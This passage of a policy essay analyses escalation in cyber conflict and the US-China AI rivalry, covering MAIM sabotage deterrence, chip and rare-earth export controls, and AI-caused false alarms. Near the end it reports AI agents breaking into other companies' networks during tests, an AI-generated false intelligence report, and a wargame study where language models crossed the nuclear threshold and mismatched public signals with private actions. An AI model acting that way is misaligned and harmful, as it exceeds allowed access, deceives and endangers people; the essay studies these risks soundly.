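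The counts also treat every system alike, so an intrusion into 10,000 home modems scores higher than one into a single server that passes on warnings of nuclear attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a *Texas National Security Review* analysis of a possible Sino-American crisis, highlights intrusions made to prepare later attacks, which can look like espionage. Such an intrusion may have had no effect when the victim finds it, so neither the counts nor Manzo's test would capture the victim's alarm about its intent.

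The historical evidence is also thin. Fischerkeller and Harknett give three cases of physical damage, but they say only that a cyber operation is believed to have caused one of them, a 2008 pipeline explosion in Turkey.

Fischerkeller and Harknett accept, however, that widening or compounding could lead to escalation in a severe crisis, and that a state losing power over a long period might break out of agreed competition. Fischerkeller went further in a later Atlantic Council essay, *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, noting that nobody has experience of cyber operations during a militarised crisis between two nuclear-armed peers and finding no basis in academic research for confidence that they would be harmless. The original conclusion is reasonable for everyday espionage and disruption, but it should not reassure a government already close to war.

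### Evidence of restraint

Erica and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that cyber operations rarely cause escalation. Secrecy and deniability give leaders time to calm down, and leaders may not want to lose a valuable source of intelligence by using their access for an attack. In the chapter *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (2023), they test the theory against several years of incident data and case studies of the United States and its rivals China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They chose pairs of states between which escalation seemed most likely and found overwhelming support for their theory.

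An earlier Cato Institute analysis of cyber incidents from 2000 to 2016 likewise found few attacks that sought a decisive effect and little sign that one attack led to another. Such data are good evidence of how rivals have behaved, but they include only detected and disclosed incidents, and they come mostly from periods when the rivals were not fighting each other.

Survey experiments can compare attacks that have never happened. In Good Authority, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described an experiment in which almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through Amazon's online labour market, read about a hypothetical attack on critical infrastructure. Schneider (2018) sets out nine versions of an attack on a power plant, combining three means (cyber, conventional and nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, loss of life and nuclear fallout). This let the researchers vary the weapon while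 keeping the harm the same.

When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 per cent of participants supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 per cent if it was conventional and 62 per cent if it was nuclear. If people judged attacks only by their effects, the three figures would have been about equal. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later article on public support for retaliation, cites Kreps and Schneider's 2019 study for the same general result. Manzo's test is therefore better as advice to officials than as a description of how the public reacts.

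The experiment did not measure what a president would do, or how people in Beijing or Moscow would respond. Kreps and Schneider also suggest that participants may have been unable to imagine a cyberattack that killed thousands, because none had happened. Support for bombing another country was still not negligible, at 42 per cent.

Leal and Musgrave (2023) ran an experiment that varied several features of a cyberattack at once. Americans generally preferred to retaliate in kind, but they became more willing to escalate as the economic damage and deaths increased. The use of cyber means may thus reduce support for escalation, but less so as the harm grows.

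Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that the effect of cyber capabilities depends on the situation, which could reconcile the evidence of restraint with fears of escalation. In fairly peaceful times, cyber capabilities work as a pressure-release valve because they give leaders a nonlethal way to act, but in an acute crisis they may help to start a war. If so, decades of restraint in ordinary competition are weak evidence about the first days of a war over Taiwan.

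The Lonergans recognise a similar exception. In *Plausible Escalation Scenarios for the Future* (2023), another chapter of their book, they say the danger is greatest when a cyber operation affects a state's ability to fight, especially during a conflict. They base this on hypothetical scenarios and caution against reading too much into them.

### Wormholes and nuclear forces

The more pessimistic writers focus on these exceptional conditions. Hersman (2020), in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, argues that a conflict could jump from disinformation or cyber operations to a nuclear crisis without passing through conventional war. Kahn had allowed for sudden "eruption" to all-out war, but Hersman is particularly concerned with states that make this jump inadvertently while using tactics they consider safely below the level of armed conflict.

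She writes that a convincing forgery could persuade leaders to act before anyone exposes it, or that public anger over a false story could push them to act even if they know it is false. She adds that a flood of contradictory reports could delay a decision, and that false claims could undermine public confidence in the nuclear command system without any intrusion into it.

Hersman's main example is the February 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan. After a suicide bombing killed 40 Indian paramilitaries in Kashmir, the two countries carried out airstrikes and Pakistan shot down an Indian jet. India said its pilot had first shot down a Pakistani F-16, but American officials reportedly counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing. The crisis shows that governments can disagree about basic facts during a confrontation, but it does not show a jump to nuclear escalation. Hersman herself notes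 that the competing stories may have helped both sides claim victory and stop, though she fears the reprieve is only temporary.

*Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), focuses more on the overlap between conventional and nuclear forces. In June 2025, Ukraine used 117 drones to attack airfields across Russia. The apparent targets were long-range aircraft that had launched cruise missiles at Ukraine, but an estimated 10 to 13 of the disabled bombers could also carry nuclear weapons. Moscow could have concluded that Ukraine wanted to weaken Russia's nuclear forces, or that Western governments were involved. Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response, but officials did not.

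The bombers' ability to carry nuclear weapons made the strike dangerous, even though aircraft hitting other aircraft on the ground was not especially new. A cyber operation could create the same uncertainty more quietly. Acton (2020) points out in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a state could mistake espionage against its nuclear systems for an attack on them.

Neither Hersman nor Wan estimates how likely nuclear escalation is. They argue from past incidents and possible scenarios, and no one used nuclear weapons in any of the incidents. That is somewhat reassuring, but the record is short, and a disaster with a small chance of happening in each crisis could easily not have happened yet.

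Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the most relevant experiment, a wargame with 580 players. Uncertainty about cyber weaknesses in nuclear systems did not give players an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from players who were overconfident in their ability to exploit the other side's weaknesses. Players do not face the real consequences of a mistake, but the result suggests that confidence in one's own cyber intrusions may be more dangerous than fear of a hidden intrusion by the other side.

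Wan proposes that governments tell each other which systems they value most and which acts they would find especially escalatory. In 2021, Russia and the United States began to discuss putting nuclear command and communications systems off limits to cyber operations. Agreeing on a few forbidden targets would be easier than agreeing on a complete escalation ladder. But where the same network serves both conventional and nuclear forces, an intruder might still violate such an agreement without knowing it.

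## Compound and cross-domain escalation in the rivalry over AI

A government that fears a rival's progress in AI could try to disable the rival's datacentres. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this possibility. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, and the fear of sabotage would hold both back. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

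MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but instead of threatening to retaliate after an attack, a state disrupts a rival's project once it considers the project an imminent threat. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this pre-emption with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

They reason that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might invent weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that the rivals could not trust its promises not to use them. The most plausible route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. This could turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one, or leave nobody in control of the result. Sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs datacentres too large and hot to bury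 easily, and because security at most laboratories is lax.

Analysts disagree about who would be escalating. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that the threat of sabotage is itself coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that a rival could consider it an act of war. A training run can be escalation even though it takes place entirely within a country's own borders, if a rival sees it as crossing a threshold. But Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence that way.

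### From espionage to unrelated assets

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks on their own escalation ladder. They do not sort the steps by Kahn's three ways of escalating, so the last column below is an interpretation.

| Step | Example | Closest of Kahn's ways |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies obtain details of a rival's training runs | None, as long as both sides treat spying as routine |
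| Covert sabotage | An insider or hacker quietly degrades a training run | Increasing intensity |
| Overt cyberattack | Hackers disable a datacentre's cooling or power | Increasing intensity |
| Physical strike | Missiles hit a datacentre or a power plant | Increasing intensity, in a new domain |
| Broader attacks | Missiles hit many datacentres | Increasing intensity and widening the area |
| Threats to assets unrelated to AI | A state threatens a distant base or a client of its rival | Compounding, if it carries out the threat |

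Moving from hacking to missiles probably crosses a threshold. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted practice. Under Manzo's effects test, a missile and a piece of malware that wrecked the same cooling system would rate about equally, but the victim's government probably wouldn't see them as equivalent.

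The threat to unrelated assets comes closest to compound escalation. If China warned that it would blockade Taiwan unless an American company stopped a training run, it would link two disputes, as on Rung 4 of Kahn's ladder. The escalation would become compound when Chinese ships began the blockade.

A conflict over Taiwan could also come first. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. The attacks would then add a confrontation over AI, which might outlast the one over Taiwan.

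Delaney also ranks what China might do to American AI by severity, from cyberattacks through hired saboteurs, assassinations of leading researchers and missile strikes to nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across the United States. These steps mostly increase intensity. He mentions sanctions, export controls and proxy wars only in an endnote, as pressure not directly related to AI.

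Such outside pressure may matter more than its place in an endnote suggests. Rehman and his colleagues point out that a state that gives up its AI project loses roughly what it would lose to successful sabotage. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values the project at 100 and expects sabotage to succeed four times in five. Racing then has an expected value of 20, while stopping gets it nothing. Sabotage alone may therefore not deter the government, which will stop only if racing brings a further expected loss of more than 20. One way to impose that loss is to threaten something unrelated to AI. But compound escalation then has the same difficulty that Epstein found with Cuba, because a government that expects AI to make it dominant may not give that up to save a base or a client state.

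Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival races anyway. Threats against the riskiest methods, especially recursion, may steer the rival towards safer ones, and it must divert resources from research to protection. This is a good case that MAIM can slow a rival down, which is a weaker claim than that it can deter one. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would race at all costs if it expected such a response.

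### Observation, thresholds and retaliation

MAIM requires governments to know how close their rivals are to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they may not be able to. Spies can count chips and datacentres, but progress also depends on algorithms, which are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a model it had developed for much less than leading American models cost. Research is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough may come too fast for a rival to notice and respond.

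A mistake in either direction could be disastrous. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and respond too late. Each side also knows that the other may attack on a suspicion, which gives both a reason to attack first. More spying would not necessarily help, because monitoring a rival's progress looks much like stealing its secrets to get ahead.

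Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that most projections allow months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence, and that MAIM would give states a reason to accept inspections. The first point is fair, but a government that has prepared to sabotage its rivals at short notice can do more harm on a false alarm than one that has not. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that visibility is probably high as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. They note that security would have to keep out terrorists while still letting rival states look in and interfere, and they rate the risk of war under such a regime as high.

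Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* both find the red lines unclear. Recursion, the obvious candidate, can happen gradually as AI systems take over research. Delaney points out that the United States could also enlarge its training runs in small steps, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider recursion a usable red line and argue that deterrence does not need precise ones. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid, though rivals may have had other reasons not to. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that, if all other communication fails, a state can use an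 early act of sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival would then have escalated inadvertently. That may be tolerable if the response is to spoil a training run, but not if it is a missile strike.

The two sides' arguments about retaliation partly address different questions. Wildeford objects that MAIM lacks the assured retaliation and easy attribution of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because the sabotage itself removes the threat. But Delaney asks how the victim would respond. China might hold back because it expected the United States to retaliate fiercely, and AI infrastructure is so closely tied to the economy and the military that an attack could look worse than China intended. The RAND authors doubt that MAIM's threat is credible at all. One of them repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that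 neither country can carry it out without nuclear weapons.

Delaney puts rough numbers on the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it. He gives a 60 per cent chance that China, if it expected this, would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. The estimates are guesses, and the steps are not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

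*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient instead, so that a rival would gain less by attacking it. Supporters of MAIM warn against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Resilience would make minor sabotage less useful, but a rival that still feared for its survival might turn to heavier attacks or to targets elsewhere.

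### Chips and rare earths

In 2025 China and the United States put pressure on each other's AI industries without attacking anything. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. China dominates the refining of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and many electronics. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and related magnets. Later that month, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier controls. Washington reversed course on the H20 in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the negotiations over magnets.

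The dispute sharpened in the autumn. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its controls and claimed authority over some foreign-made goods containing Chinese material. It also announced case-by-case reviews of exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff the next day. On 30 October he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and the two governments agreed to suspend their autumn measures for a year. The older American chip controls and China's April licensing rules remained. In September 2026 the governments extended their trade truce by two months, according to WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026).

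This was probably not compound escalation, because both governments were using export licences in a dispute that already covered tariffs and technology. They also settled the autumn measures in a single bargain, whereas a separate confrontation might have continued after the settlement. The case for calling it compounding is that Washington had defended its chip controls as security policy, separate from trade, and China answered in a market where it was stronger.

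The exchange therefore looks more like bargaining within one dispute than compound escalation. Of Kahn's three forms of escalation, it most resembles increasing intensity, because each side found new ways to hurt the other's industries. Trump's tariff threat suggests that Washington saw the October controls as crossing a threshold, so they were probably an escalation, even if not a compound one. China's claim over foreign-made goods came closest to compound escalation because it affected companies in countries allied with the United States, but China suspended that rule within weeks.

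### Whether AI would keep cyber conflict in cyberspace

Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog collected 48 propositions about cyber conflict, including that it escalates within cyberspace but has not yet escalated out of it. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considers how AI might change each proposition. He concludes that AI will help attackers in some respects and defenders in others, and that there is no single answer for cyberspace as a whole.

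AI could keep a conflict in cyberspace by making retaliation there easier. If hackers shut down a datacentre, the victim's government will want to respond, and its own hackers may need months to find a way into a comparable target. AI agents that did the work in days would give it an alternative to bombing. But they would also make it easier to start a conflict. A government that let them retaliate automatically would also lose the delay that, according to the Lonergans, gives leaders time to calm down.

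Easier retaliation helps only if both sides are capable of it. A state whose AI was far behind might be unable to retaliate in cyberspace and might instead respond where it was stronger, for example by harassing shipping or attacking one of its rival's allies. This would be compound escalation, much like the options Pape describes Iran having against the United States.

Better defences could also turn a cyber conflict into a physical one. A state that could no longer hack a project it considered a mortal threat would have to either accept the project or strike it physically. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects. That position is consistent with the theory, but it would leave the projects easier for thieves and terrorists to break into.

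AI agents might also start an incident that no government ordered. Biddle (2026) notes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. If an agent entered a foreign military network in this way, the escalation would be accidental, but the victim might reasonably suspect an attack.

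### False alarms and the US–China channel

AI can also mislead the people who decide whether to act. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report that circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Biddle says that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, and that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

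An interception would have been compound escalation, because it would have added a confrontation with China to the war with Iran. It would not fit neatly under accidental or inadvertent escalation, because American commanders would have meant to stop the ship and would probably have known that China would object strongly. But they would have been wrong about what the ship carried.

In September 2026 the two governments announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents, which might help with such errors. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also provide for a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The two sides agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications as well, ABC News reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026)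 point out in *Before the first AI crisis*.

The channel could help if an AI agent escaped from a test or a datacentre failed for no obvious reason, because the governments could ask or explain what had happened before either acted. It would do less against deliberate escalation. It might not have helped with the ship either, since officers who believed it was carrying nuclear components might not have wanted to warn Beijing. Under MAIM, a state close to superintelligence would also have a strong reason to lie about its progress, so its rival might not believe a reassuring message.

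### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither saw the other's choice until it had made its own. The program occasionally replaced an action with a more escalatory one, and only the side whose action had been replaced knew that this was an accident.

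The models readily crossed the nuclear threshold, although all-out strategic attacks were rare. Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. Deadlines made a large difference. Against other models, Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 per cent with one. Each rate comes from only four to eight games, and the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. The results justify testing a model under time pressure before using it to advise a government, but they do not show how human leaders would behave.

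Payne adapted Kahn's 44 rungs into 30 options, ranging from surrender through conventional operations to thermonuclear war. The models received descriptions of the options without their ranks, so they had to infer which were more escalatory. Because the options form a single scale of violence, the results are evidence about how far the models would intensify a crisis, but not about whether a model losing one confrontation would open another.
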